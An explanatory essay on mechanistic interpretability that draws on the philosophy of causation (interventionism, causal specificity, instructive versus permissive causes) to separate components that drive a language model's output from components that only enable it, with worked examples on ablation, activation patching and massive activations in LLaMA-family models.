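# Telling components that drive a model's behaviour from components that only enable it

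## Causes, enabling conditions and interventions on a network

Philosophers distinguish the cause of an event from the conditions that enable it. When someone lights a match by striking it, the flame needs both the strike and the oxygen in the air. Yet almost anyone would say that the strike caused the flame, and would treat the oxygen as only a necessary condition.

The distinction matters in mechanistic interpretability, which explains what a neural network does by finding the internal parts responsible. Its standard experiment is to change one part of a network and observe the effect on the output. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but stops doing so when a researcher disables some component. That component may carry the information that the country is France, or later parts of the network may need it in order to work at all, whichever country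 the sentence names. A *driver* is a component whose varying state determines which output the model gives. An *enabler* must be intact for the behaviour to occur but does not determine which output the model gives. Someone who wants the model to say "Rome" needs to find the driver, because tampering with an enabler would probably only break the model.

### Why the usual definition of a cause lets in both

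The idea of causation behind these experiments comes from the philosopher James Woodward's account, called interventionism. As Millière and Buckner describe it in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability distribution of Y, while every other variable in the system stays fixed. The intervention must also affect Y only through X. For example, holding a blowtorch to a match while striking it would not show whether striking lights the match, because the blowtorch could light it without the strike.

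By this definition, striking the match and the presence of oxygen are both causes of the flame, because removing either one while holding the other fixed prevents the flame. Necessity and sufficiency don't distinguish them either, because each factor is necessary for this particular flame and neither is sufficient without the other.

Interventionism is meant to separate causes from mere correlates, so this is not a defect in it. A researcher can often train a small classifier to read some property of the input off a network's activations (the numbers its components compute), even when the network doesn't use that property. Intervening on the activations shows whether the network uses it. But once two components have both passed that test, the interventionist definition doesn't distinguish them any further, and telling them apart requires another criterion.

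### What varies and what stays constant

One candidate comes from psychology. Cheng and Novick (1991), in *Causes versus enabling conditions*, proposed that people judge causes relative to a "focal set", the set of cases that a question implicitly compares. Someone who wants to know what caused a forest fire is comparing this occasion with other occasions in the same forest when nothing burned. Over that set, people estimate how much a factor *i* changes the chance of the effect:

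ΔP = P(effect, given *i* present) − P(effect, given *i* absent)

The difference is large for lightning, so lightning is a cause. The difference for oxygen can't be computed, because no case in the set lacks oxygen and the second term would require dividing by zero. Cheng and Novick class such a constant factor as an enabling condition if it makes a difference in some other focal set, and as irrelevant if it makes none in any, as with the stones on the forest floor.

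A change of comparison can therefore turn an enabling condition into a cause. Cheng and Novick take an example from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré. If a fire broke out in a laboratory that takes special care to keep oxygen out during an experiment, it would be natural to blame the oxygen.

Their experiments support the proposal fairly well. In one, 78 students read about a farmer whose corn grew in some fields but failed in others with depleted soil, and about a yard where dandelions grew in the sun but not in the shade. Among students who interpreted the questions as intended, about 90% called soil nutrients a cause of the corn's growth, but only 7% called them a cause of the dandelions' growth, since the soil in the yard was the same throughout. For sunlight, 93% called it a cause of the dandelions' growth and 12% called it a cause of the corn's. Water was constant in both stories,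 and 84% called it a mere condition, though everyone agreed that plants need it. The pattern was the same whether the varying factor was common or rare, which is evidence against the rival view that people pick out whatever is abnormal as the cause.

These findings concern how people use the word "cause", and the students had read a short explanation of the distinction beforehand. They do not establish that the world contains two kinds of factor. John Stuart Mill thought that people are capricious when they pick one condition as the cause, and some still argue that the distinction is only pragmatic. The proposal does give researchers something they can check, which is whether a factor varies across the cases they are comparing.

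A person whose heart stops cannot recall a list of words, so by Woodward's definition the heart's beating is a cause of recall, although nobody would look for the mechanism of memory in the heart. In 2007 the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver proposed another test, under which a part counts as relevant only if changing it changes what the whole does and setting the whole to work changes the part. Critics replied that nobody can intervene on a whole without also altering its parts. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, consider this criticism of the original test decisive.

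In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich avoid the difficulty with a revised version in which the experimenter intervenes only at particular stages of a process. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. First, the experimenter silences a touch-sensitive neuron, taps the head and checks whether the worm fails to retreat. Next, the experimenter stimulates the neuron without a tap and checks whether the worm retreats anyway. Finally, the experimenter taps the head without interfering with the neuron and uses an electrode to record whether it fires. The activity must be of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all three experiments.

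The heart is a poor candidate for a component that drives word recall. Stopping it ends the recall, but making it beat does not produce any words, and it was beating before the task began. A hard test may raise the pulse slightly, but that is a much smaller change than the stoppage that ended the recall.

That does not quite prove that the heart lies outside the mechanism, because Craver and colleagues offer their test as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. Their own counterexample is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the part of the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. Without it, pedalling would not move the bicycle, but no one can propel the bicycle by manipulating the bracket, and pedalling does not change the bracket. They still count it as a component of the drive train, so something can be part of a mechanism without driving the outcome. An enabler in a neural network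 is more like the bracket than the heart, because it may lie on the path from input to output and still stay the same whatever the input is.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all recent language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. This vector is called the *residual stream*. Each layer takes it as input and adds its output to it, so an early layer's contribution remains available to later layers unless something cancels it.

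A layer typically has an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block contains several *attention heads* that work in parallel, each moving information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The match between one token's query and another's key determines a weight, and the head's output at each position is the weighted sum of the value vectors. The *MLP block* transforms the vector at each position separately.

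After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The *logit difference* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Paris" minus "Rome". The ratio of the two probabilities is *e* to the power of this difference, so a difference of 3 makes "Paris" about 20 times as probable as "Rome". Researchers like this measure partly because it cancels contributions that the two answers share. For example, a component that makes all city names more likely raises both logits, and if it raises them equally, the difference does not change.

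### Ablation and patching, step by step

All the experiments in question have one form. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect of an intervention as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where *x* is the input, *m* is the output measure (say, the logit difference), *z* is the component's activation, z₁ is the value it takes by itself and z₂ is the value that the researcher puts in its place. The "do" marks an intervention: the researcher sets the activation from outside and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. This departs from Woodward's definition of a *direct* cause, which holds all other variables fixed. Here the later components respond to the change, and the measured effect includes their response.

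The methods differ in where z₂ comes from. An *ablation* removes a component's contribution. *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero, *mean ablation* sets it to its average over many inputs, and *resample ablation* sets it to its value on another randomly chosen input.

The choice of ablation method matters for telling drivers from enablers. Any activation is the sum of its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes both. If a component outputs the same thing on every input, its deviation is always zero, so mean and resample ablation leave it unchanged. Only zero ablation removes the constant part, which later layers may depend on.

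*Activation patching* takes z₂ from a particular second input. The researcher picks a *clean* input that produces the behaviour, such as "The capital of France is", and a *corrupted* input that differs as little as possible and does not produce it, such as "The capital of Italy is". In the direction called *denoising*, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean input and store the activations.
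2. Run it on the corrupted input and note the logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but overwrite the chosen component's activation with the stored clean one, and let everything after it compute as usual.
4. See how far the logit difference has moved towards its clean value.

*Noising* is the reverse of denoising and puts the corrupted activation into the clean run. Denoising tests whether the component's clean activation is enough to restore the answer, while noising tests whether the answer gets worse without it. The two can give quite different results for the same component.

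Because raw logit differences vary from prompt to prompt, researchers usually normalise them:

patch score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and patching a certain head into the corrupted run brings it to 1. The score is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, so patching this head recovers 60% of the gap. A denoising score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Noising starts from the clean run, so a score of 1 there means no change.

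Ablation corresponds to the experiment in which Craver and colleagues silence the neuron, and denoising to the one in which they stimulate it without a tap. Their demand for matching activity also favours patching over zero ablation. A patched value is one the component produces for some input, but the component may never produce zero, so the damage from zeroing it may come more from the unusual value than from losing what the component normally does.

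### What a comparison of two inputs leaves out

A toy network with invented numbers shows where the methods give different results. Two heads each produce a value that depends on the country. A third component, the gate, outputs 1 on every prompt, and the logit difference is this output times the sum of the two heads' values. A fourth component's output changes with the country, but nothing uses it.

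| Component | Value on clean prompt | Value on corrupted prompt | Patch score (denoising) | Clean logit difference after zero ablation | Clean logit difference after mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2 | −1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Head B | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Gate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Unused component | 4 | −4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The clean logit difference is 3 without any intervention, and mean ablation here uses the average over the two prompts. The gate is the most important component in the network under zero ablation, since removing it eliminates the preference for "Paris", but it scores zero under patching. Both results are correct. Patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on the other, so it has no effect when the two activations are identical, no matter how much the network depends on the component.

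This is partly by design. Researchers choose clean and corrupted inputs that are close together to hold constant everything the two share, including whatever components recognise English or register that a city name should come next. Patching then isolates what distinguishes France from Italy. A pair of prompts is in effect a very small focal set, in which the gate is a constant background condition, like oxygen in the explanation of a fire.

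The patch score loses a distinction that Cheng and Novick's scheme keeps. Their scheme separates a constant factor, for which no contrast exists, from a factor that varies but makes no difference. The patch score is 0 for both, so it can't distinguish the gate from the unused component, even though removing the gate breaks the network and removing the unused component has no effect. Zero ablation provides a second comparison that can tell them apart, because it adds a case in which the component is absent.

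Zero ablation has the opposite weakness. It lowers the logit difference whether it is applied to the heads or to the gate, so a researcher with only that column could list the components that matter but couldn't tell which ones drive the behaviour and which only enable it. Mean ablation behaves like patching in this example and misses the gate.

A patch score above zero can also be misleading. Zeroing the gate in the *corrupted* run removes the network's preference for "Rome" without creating one for "Paris", which moves the logit difference from −2 to 0 and gives a score of 0.4. Head B gets the same score, but it carries information about the country. Any patch that damaged the network in the same way as zeroing the gate would also score 0.4. It helps to check whether the patched model prefers "Paris" or has only stopped preferring "Rome", though Head B alone would fail this check too, since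 it can't move the logit difference above zero without Head A.

Patching results depend on the choice of inputs as well as the method. Suppose a different corrupted prompt reduced the gate to 0 but left both heads at their clean values. The corrupted logit difference would be 0. Patching the gate would restore the full difference of 3, for a score of 1, while patching either head would score 0. The network is the same, but a different component varies between the prompts, just as oxygen becomes the cause of the fire in the oxygen-free laboratory. So when researchers call a component a driver based on patching, their claim is relative to the inputs they compared.

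### Causal relevance and causal role

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, a position paper that draws on earlier experiments, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Ablating or patching a component can establish that changing it affects the behaviour, but the same effect may fit several accounts of what the component does. In their most telling example, singing breaks down at once when researchers suddenly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain. When researchers destroy the region permanently, the bird sings badly for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues think sudden silencing disturbs other circuits downstream, which would make the immediate collapse a poor guide to the region's own function.

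In neural networks, ablation can instead understate a component's contribution. After a researcher ablates an attention head, later components sometimes make up for part of the loss, an effect known as *self-repair*. Removing a component that normally contributes a good deal may therefore cause only a small drop in performance. Hu and colleagues point out that the size of this effect varies from input to input. In both cases, the measurement mixes the component's own contribution with the response of the rest of the system.

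Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, likewise hold that the field does best when it goes beyond identifying components and shows that they play well-defined causal roles. Hu and colleagues say more specifically that researchers should state the operation they think a component performs, then predict from it where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change and how, and which should stay roughly the same. They give no formula for this, and they use "role" to cover much more than whether a component drives or enables a behaviour.

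Still, the method works on the toy network. If the gate only enables the answer, halving it should weaken the model's preference on every prompt without reversing it, and the logit difference does go from 3 to 1.5 for France and from −2 to −1 for Italy. If the two heads carry the country, giving both of them their Italian values in the French prompt should make the model answer "Rome", and the logit difference does fall to −2. Distinguishing these hypotheses requires seeing how the output changes as the component takes a range of states, which zero ablation cannot show. Philosophers of causation call this relationship specificity and have tried to measure it formally.

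## Stability and specificity in a simple radio

The standard illustration of specificity is a radio with an on-off switch and a tuning dial, which James Woodward used in a 2010 paper on causation in biology. Whether a listener hears the news depends on both controls. Turning the switch off produces silence, and turning the dial replaces the news with music or a football match. Both controls are therefore causes of what the listener hears under Woodward's interventionist definition. But only the dial lets the listener choose among stations, which makes it a driver. The switch is an enabler because it only determines whether the selected station is heard.

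### Stability, proportionality and specificity

Woodward's paper describes three properties that causal relationships can have to different degrees. A relationship is *stable* to the extent that it still holds when background conditions change. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) gives the example of an imaginary gene that makes people take risks. The claim that this gene causes bungee jumping holds only for people who can afford to jump and live near a place that offers it. The claim that the gene causes risk-taking is more stable because it holds wherever there is some risk to take.

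In *Coherent Causal Control*, the philosopher of biology Marcel Weber summarizes *proportionality* as choosing causal variables that contain all and only the relevant information about the effect.

*Specificity* has two senses. *Fine-grained specificity* is the degree to which different states of the cause produce different states of the effect. A dimmer has more of it than a toggle switch, to borrow an example from another paper, Weber's *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, which also quotes Woodward's definition in full. Its main conditions are these:

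- The cause and the effect each have a number of possible states.
- A given state of the cause nearly always leads to the same state of the effect.
- Not too many states of the cause lead to the same state of the effect.
- Some state of the cause produces each of the effect's states, or most of them.

The pattern must also hold under interventions on the cause. While the radio is on, the dial meets all four conditions. The switch has only two states, and turning it on leads to different stations on different occasions.

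The other sense is *one-to-one specificity*, the ideal of one cause with one effect. Smoking is not very specific to lung cancer in this sense, because smoking has many other effects and lung cancer has other causes, such as asbestos. A cause can be fine-grained without being one-to-one. For example, a dial that changed the volume and the room lighting along with the station would still give the listener fine control over the station. For a network component, the nearest equivalent is task specificity, the degree to which intervening on the component affects one task but not others.

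### Why stability can favour the switch

Stability alone can pick out the enabler as the more important cause. Suppose the dial has eight positions, each with its own station. Turning the switch off stops the sound at all eight, while moving the dial changes the sound only when the switch is on. Ranking the controls by how reliably they make a difference would therefore put the switch first.

The gate in the toy network has the same advantage over the two heads. When ablating a component causes damage on every prompt, it is therefore easy to mistake this for evidence that the component drives the behaviour.

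The ranking also depends on how we describe the effect. If the effect is hearing the news, not just hearing something, turning the switch on produces it at only one of the eight dial positions, while turning the dial to the news station produces it in one of the two switch positions. By that count the dial has the more stable relationship. But neither count is very secure, because they use different backgrounds, dial positions for the switch and switch positions for the dial. Blanchard and colleagues point out that stability is easy to compare only when one claim holds in every circumstance where the other does, and in some others.

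Blanchard and colleagues also show that a claim can become more stable without applying to more situations. High cholesterol causes heart disease only if the cholesterol is low-density. The claim "high levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" includes this condition, so it no longer fails when the condition is absent. They call this form of stability *guidance* and distinguish it from *breadth*, which means holding in more circumstances. "When the radio is on, the dial selects the station" has more guidance than "the dial selects the station" for the same reason. Similarly, a researcher who finds that a component controls the output only on certain prompts can make the finding more stable by stating which prompts.

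### Specificity in bits

For fine-grained specificity, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a measure from information theory:

SPEC = I(Ĉ;E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

Here C is the cause and E is the effect. H stands for entropy, which is the average uncertainty about a variable in bits. For a variable whose states *e* have probabilities P(*e*), it is

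H(E) = −Σ P(*e*) log₂ P(*e*)

A variable with eight equally likely states has an entropy of 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to identify its state. A variable that never changes has an entropy of 0. H(E | Ĉ) is the uncertainty about the effect that remains after someone sets the cause, averaged over the settings. The mutual information I(Ĉ;E) is the effect's entropy, H(E), minus H(E | Ĉ), so it measures how much setting the cause reduces the uncertainty about the effect.

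The hat on C marks an intervention, like the "do" in the formula for ablation and patching. Suppose the radio has a display that shows the station number. Reading the display removes all uncertainty about which station is playing, so the ordinary mutual information is high. But sticking a different number over the display would not change the station, so the mutual information with the hat is 0. A classifier that reads a property off a network's activations is like someone reading the display.

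Griffiths and colleagues emphasise that the measure is well defined only with a probability distribution over the states of the cause. In the radio, the choice of distribution affects which control scores higher.

### Working out the scores

Let *x* be the position of the dial, from 1 to 8, with each position equally likely. Let *g* be the switch, with 1 for on and 0 for off. It is on with probability *p*, independently of the dial. The output is

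y = g·x

so *y* is the number of the station, or 0 for silence. The calculation takes three steps.

1. *Find the uncertainty before any intervention.* Silence has probability 1 − *p* and each station has probability *p*/8. This gives H(*y*) = h(*p*) + 3*p*, where h(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). The function h is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about whether the radio is on.
2. *Set the dial.* The only thing left to find out is whether the radio is on, so the remaining uncertainty is h(*p*). The dial therefore scores 3*p* bits.
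3. *Set the switch.* With the switch off there is no uncertainty left, and with it on there are still 3 bits. The average is 3*p*, so the switch scores h(*p*) bits.

| Probability that the radio is on | Dial (3*p*) | Switch (h(*p*)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.2 | 0.6 bits | 0.72 bits |

The dial scores higher than the switch when the radio is usually on, but the ranking reverses when *p* falls below about 0.29. The reversal is correct for prediction, because if the radio is silent 80% of the time, someone who wants to predict the sound gains more from setting the switch than from setting the dial. But the radio works exactly as before, so the score must depend on more than what each part does in the mechanism.

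The probability *p* that the switch is on describes the cause in the switch's score but the background in the dial's score. Holding the background fixed shows the difference. The dial has full control when the switch is on, scoring 3 bits, and none when it is off, scoring 0. Its overall score of 3*p* is the average of these two results. The switch scores h(*p*) at every dial position.

The dial's score also depends on the number of stations. With 1,024 stations, the dial would score 10*p* bits, and the switch would score higher only if the radio were on less than about 0.3% of the time. The switch can never score more than 1 bit, however many stations there are, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, and a variable with two states has at most 1 bit of entropy.

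This ceiling is 1 bit for activation patching with one clean and one corrupted prompt, because each component then has at most two states. A component that works like a switch and happens to differ between the two prompts therefore looks the same as one that works like a dial. A researcher needs more prompts to tell them apart. For instance, the researcher could store a component's activations on prompts about eight countries, patch each one into the same run, and see whether the patches produce eight different capitals or only two outcomes.

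The switch scores 0 at *p* = 1 for the same reason that the gate in the toy network had a patch score of 0. If the off position has some probability, the switch scores above 0, but a part with no connection to the speaker would still score 0.

### Which interventions should count

Anyone computing a score that depends on a distribution has to choose the distribution. Griffiths and colleagues compared several choices in the biology of proteins. A cell copies a gene into RNA and, in many organisms, then splices the RNA, cutting out some segments and joining the rest. The resulting messenger RNA determines the order of the amino acids in a protein. Philosophers of biology dispute whether DNA has any special role in determining that order, since splicing and much other machinery also affect it.

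One choice is to count only the variation found in an actual population. As Weber recounts, Griffiths and colleagues applied this to a fruit-fly gene called DSCAM, whose RNA the cell can splice in 38,016 ways. If these are all equally likely, splicing scores log₂ 38,016, or 15.2 bits. DNA scores 0, because every neuron in the population had the same DNA. Weber objects that such scores depend so much on the population that it is difficult to compare them systematically. In *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology* (2017), he adds the case of red blood cell precursors, which make only haemoglobin. Their genes do not vary from cell to cell in the relevant way, yet it seems natural to describe what those genes do in the same terms as in any other cell.

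If we instead count every possible intervention, far too many things become specific causes. Transfer RNA molecules match each three-letter stretch of messenger RNA to an amino acid. In principle, an experimenter could make any sequence of amino acids from one unchanged messenger RNA by swapping the transfer RNA molecules after each step of the assembly. Transfer RNA would then be as specific a cause as the gene, although biologists regard it as part of the machinery that reads the gene.

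Weber's solution is to count only *biologically normal* interventions. These are changes that natural processes, such as mutation, could also bring about, and that are compatible with the continued existence of the organism or cell. Changing one gene usually meets both conditions. Changing what the transfer RNA molecules match would alter all the cell's other proteins too, and kill it. Altering only the few molecules that assemble a single protein would spare the cell, but no natural process does that. Weber then picks the most specific of the causes that normal interventions can vary, which he argues are DNA and messenger RNA.

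The radio shows why some restriction of this kind is necessary. Multiplication is symmetrical, so nothing in the formula *y* = *g*·*x* makes *g* the switch and *x* the dial. If an experimenter fixed *x* at 1 and could set *g* to any whole number from 1 to 8, *g* would select the station as finely as the dial does. *g* counts as a switch only because it is always 0 or 1 in ordinary use.

For a network component, an obvious counterpart of Weber's first condition is that some ordinary input produces the new activation. Patching in an activation from an ordinary prompt meets this condition, but zeroing a component that is never zero on ordinary inputs does not. A counterpart of the second condition would be that the model still produces sensible text after the change.

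The analogy is weaker on why these conditions should matter. Weber justifies them by biology's aim of explaining how organisms stay alive, reproduce and evolve. A language model has no comparable standard of normal functioning, so the researcher must decide which inputs count as ordinary. Someone who studies attacks on a model may care most about activations that ordinary text never produces.

Abnormal interventions are still useful under this restriction. Weber says that transfer RNA is still causally relevant, and that some of the excluded cases are needed to express this. Zeroing the gate in the toy network is also informative, even though the result should not count towards the gate's specificity.

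### Instructive and permissive causes

Biologists make a distinction similar to the one between drivers and enablers. In an embryo, a signal from the optic vesicle, a part of the developing eye, makes the neighbouring tissue form a lens. Biologists call a signal that changes how tissue develops in this way *instructive*, and they call the surrounding material that supports the cells *permissive*. The developmental biologist Scott Gilbert compares instructive signals to the reviewers of his textbook, who can persuade him to change its content, and permissive material to the publisher and printer, who only make it possible for the book to appear.

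Woodward suggested that instructive causes are more specific than permissive ones. Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott’s permissive and instructive cause distinction*, develops this suggestion by requiring both kinds of specificity. An instructive cause has a wider range of influence than the other causes of the same effect, as SPEC measures it, and is also closer to one-to-one. A permissive cause is lower on both counts. For Bourrat, one-to-one specificity concerns the states of a cause and an effect, and not how many different effects the cause has. A convenient form of his measure is

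one-to-one score = I(Ĉ;E) / H(Ĉ,E)

where H(Ĉ,E) is the uncertainty about the cause and the effect taken together. (Bourrat himself uses 1 minus this quantity, so that lower numbers mean greater specificity.) The score is 1 if every state of the cause goes with exactly one state of the effect and the other way round, and 0 if setting the cause makes no difference.

With eight stations and the radio on half the time, the dial scores 1.5/4, or 0.375, and the switch scores 1/2.5, or 0.4. The dial scores below 1 because every position leads to silence half the time. The switch does so because turning it on can lead to any of eight stations, though you can always tell from the sound whether it is on. The dial therefore has the wider range of influence, but the switch is slightly closer to one-to-one, so Bourrat's criterion is inconclusive. He accepts this result and says the distinction loses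 its appeal for a dial with fewer than ten positions. With 16 stations, the dial scores 0.4 and the switch 0.33, so the dial is ahead on both measures.

His criterion works less well for a radio that is on only a fifth of the time. With eight stations, the one-to-one scores are 0.16 for the dial and 0.55 for the switch. The switch also has the higher SPEC, so it would count as the instructive cause. If the radio is always on, the scores are 1 for the dial and 0 for the switch, as they should be. The criterion therefore needs something like Weber's restriction, or at least a decision about how often the background conditions hold.

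Bourrat's paper criticised earlier work by the philosopher Brett Calcott, who also helped develop the SPEC measure. In his reply, *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, Calcott sees no reason to merge the two kinds of specificity. DNA has an enormous number of possible sequences and so a wide range of influence, but it is far from one-to-one, because different sequences can produce the same protein. By Bourrat's standard, DNA might be neither clearly instructive nor clearly permissive, even though it is one of the most important causes in biology.

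Calcott's more important objection is that a permissive cause can be a trigger, not only a background condition like the oxygen around a match. Biologists found a signal in the embryo that leads to the formation of almost the whole organised body, including the nervous system. The signal is simple and sets off a process the cells already had the means to carry out, though many had assumed that a signal with such a complicated result must contain detailed instructions. It is a trigger because development takes a different course when it arrives, but it is still permissive because the complexity of the outcome comes from elsewhere, typically the DNA.

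In Calcott's analysis, a permissive cause can be a reliable trigger, with each of its states leading to one definite outcome. The instructive cause is highly specific, but it controls how another cause acts. He thinks the original radio is too simple to show this.

A different radio, invented for this example, has a selector with two positions, A and B, and its owner can store any of eight stations under each. Once the owner has stored two different stations, moving the selector reliably switches between them, and the selector scores 1 bit if both positions are equally likely. The stored pair of stations determines what the selector does. There are 64 possible pairs, so choosing one gives 6 bits of control over how the selector works. In Calcott's terms, the selector would be the permissive cause and the stored pair the instructive one.

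Now suppose someone measures the selector across many such radios, whose owners chose both stations at random. Position A leads to each of the eight stations equally often, and so does position B. The selector's score falls from 1 bit to 0, even though the selector works reliably in every radio that stores two different stations. This supports Calcott's view that one should compare the two causes by holding one fixed while varying the other, not only by averaging over all their combinations.

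### What the two views imply for a network component

Bourrat's view is close to the distinction between drivers and enablers. To apply it, a researcher would set each component to its activations from many prompts, record the outputs and compute both scores. A head whose activations from eight country prompts lead to eight different capitals would be a driver. A gate that can only let the answer through or block it would be an enabler, unless the researcher measured it mostly on prompts where it is closed. Components with one high score and one low score would remain unclassified.

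Suppose a component has two states, one that makes a model answer in English and one that makes it answer in French. Its specificity is at most 1 bit, but changing its state alters nearly every word of the answer. In Calcott's terms, the component would be a permissive cause, and the instructive cause would be whatever determines each state's effect, such as the weights that later layers apply to the component's output. Yet the component is not just an enabler, because its state determines which of two answers the model gives. "Permissive" in Calcott's sense therefore does not mean "enabling", and a low specificity score does not by itself show that a component is only an enabler.

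Biology has causes of this kind. In *Coherent Causal Control*, Weber describes how insulin makes various organs take up sugar, promotes the building of fat and inhibits its breakdown. Together these changes put the body into an energy-storing state. A cause that coordinates many others may have only two settings and still be an important means of control. Anyone trying to steer a model's behaviour would presumably care about such a component as much as about one that works like a dial.

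Attention heads may be a case where one component controls how another acts. Suppose an earlier component affects only a head's query, and so determines whether the head copies the first or the second name in a sentence. Changing this component would switch the model's answer from "Anna" to "Ben" in "Anna met Ben", and from "Ben" to "Anna" in "Ben met Anna". The component is a driver because it determines which name the model gives within either sentence. But a researcher who averaged over equal numbers of both sentences would find no relation between the component's state and the name, and would give it a score of 0.

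## Massive activations in language models

The gate in the toy network produced the same value on every prompt, yet the network could not answer without it. Trained language models contain numbers that behave much like this gate. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few entries in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest and barely change from one text to another. The model stopped working when the researchers set these entries to zero, but almost nothing changed when they used the entries' average values instead.

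### How large and how constant they are

In one middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights, the median activation magnitude was 0.2 and the largest was 2,622. Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation *massive* if its magnitude is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. A short sentence produces roughly 40,000 activations in each layer of this model, and at most four of them are massive.

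A model's massive activations always occur in the same places. In LLaMA2-7B they occupy two fixed entries of the hidden-state vector, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In the larger LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token, whatever that token is. Massive activations appear suddenly after an early layer (the second, in LLaMA2-7B) and keep almost the same value until the last few layers.

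Massive activations vary little from text to text. Over 100 long texts, the two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141.0 and 83.0, about 5.5% of each average. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation is only about 1% of the average. Ordinary activations are much smaller but vary a great deal relative to their size, as one would expect of numbers that carry information about the text.

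### Setting them to zero and setting them to their average

Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear. They measured the effect with *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

LLaMA2-7B normally has a perplexity of 5.47 on a collection of Wikipedia articles and an average accuracy of 68.95% on five reasoning and question-answering tests. Setting its massive activations to zero made the perplexity infinite and reduced the accuracy to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead left the perplexity at 5.47 and the accuracy at 68.94%. In LLaMA2-13B, setting the massive activations to zero raised the perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, while setting them to their average values left it at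 4.88.

Mean ablation removes only what varies from text to text and has little effect, so the model does not seem to use that variation. Zero ablation also removes the constant part, so the collapse means that the model depends on the average level. Mean ablation of a driver should change the model's behaviour. For example, if a component carried the country from "The capital of France is" to the output, setting it to its average over many countries would remove the information that determines the answer.

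As a control, the researchers zeroed the same number of median-sized activations, which did no harm. This control is weak because changing 0.2 to 0 is a far smaller change than changing 2,557 to 0. The mean ablation is a better control because it typically moved the largest activation by something like 141, about 700 times the size of an ordinary activation, without any damage.

Still, zero is about 18 standard deviations from the average, and such a value never occurs in ordinary use. The collapse shows that the model cannot work at zero, but it does not show that the value must be close to 2,557. An average such as perplexity can also hide rare effects. If mean ablation made one token in 10,000 about 150 times less likely, perplexity would rise only from 5.470 to about 5.473.

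The result of mean ablation also depends on which cases are averaged. A massive activation is nearly constant across texts, but within a text the same entry is close to zero at almost all other tokens. If a value of 2,557 occurs at one or two of the 4,096 positions in a long text, the average over all positions is about 1, and setting the activation to that average would be almost the same as setting it to zero. Sun, Chen and colleagues avoided this by averaging the massive activations themselves. Mean ablation therefore preserves the function of an enabling component only if the researcher averages over cases in which the component is in its normal working state.

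Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on many more models, taking separate averages for the first token and for later ones. Mean ablation was harmless almost everywhere, but the effect of zero ablation differed enormously. These are some of their perplexities on the Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
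|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

In Falcon-2-11B and Phi-4, neither intervention has much effect, so the massive activations there look more like the toy network's unused component than its gate. An activation can evidently be enormous and constant without the model depending on it. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would fail. The damage tended to be worse in models whose massive activations rise quickly in the first layers and stay flat through the middle ones, with exceptions.

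### Why patching misses them

Activation patching would not have found these activations. The earlier prompts, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", both begin with "The", and in a model of this kind the computation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The model therefore computes the same values at the first position in both runs, so patching the massive activations there gives a score of exactly 0, as it did for the gate.

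The activation at that position would differ slightly between prompts with different first words, typically by a few percent, but the mean ablation results suggest that differences of this size have no effect. Using more prompts would not help, because prompts about eight countries would give nearly the same number eight times. The activation's fine-grained specificity under ordinary interventions is therefore close to zero.

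One partial exception is that LLaMA2-7B has two massive activations instead of four when a text contains no full stop or line break. Comparing such a text with one that has a full stop could therefore reveal the pair at the full stop. The pair at the first token is present in every text, so the only way to see what happens without it is to replace it with artificial values.

### Single weights that a model cannot lose

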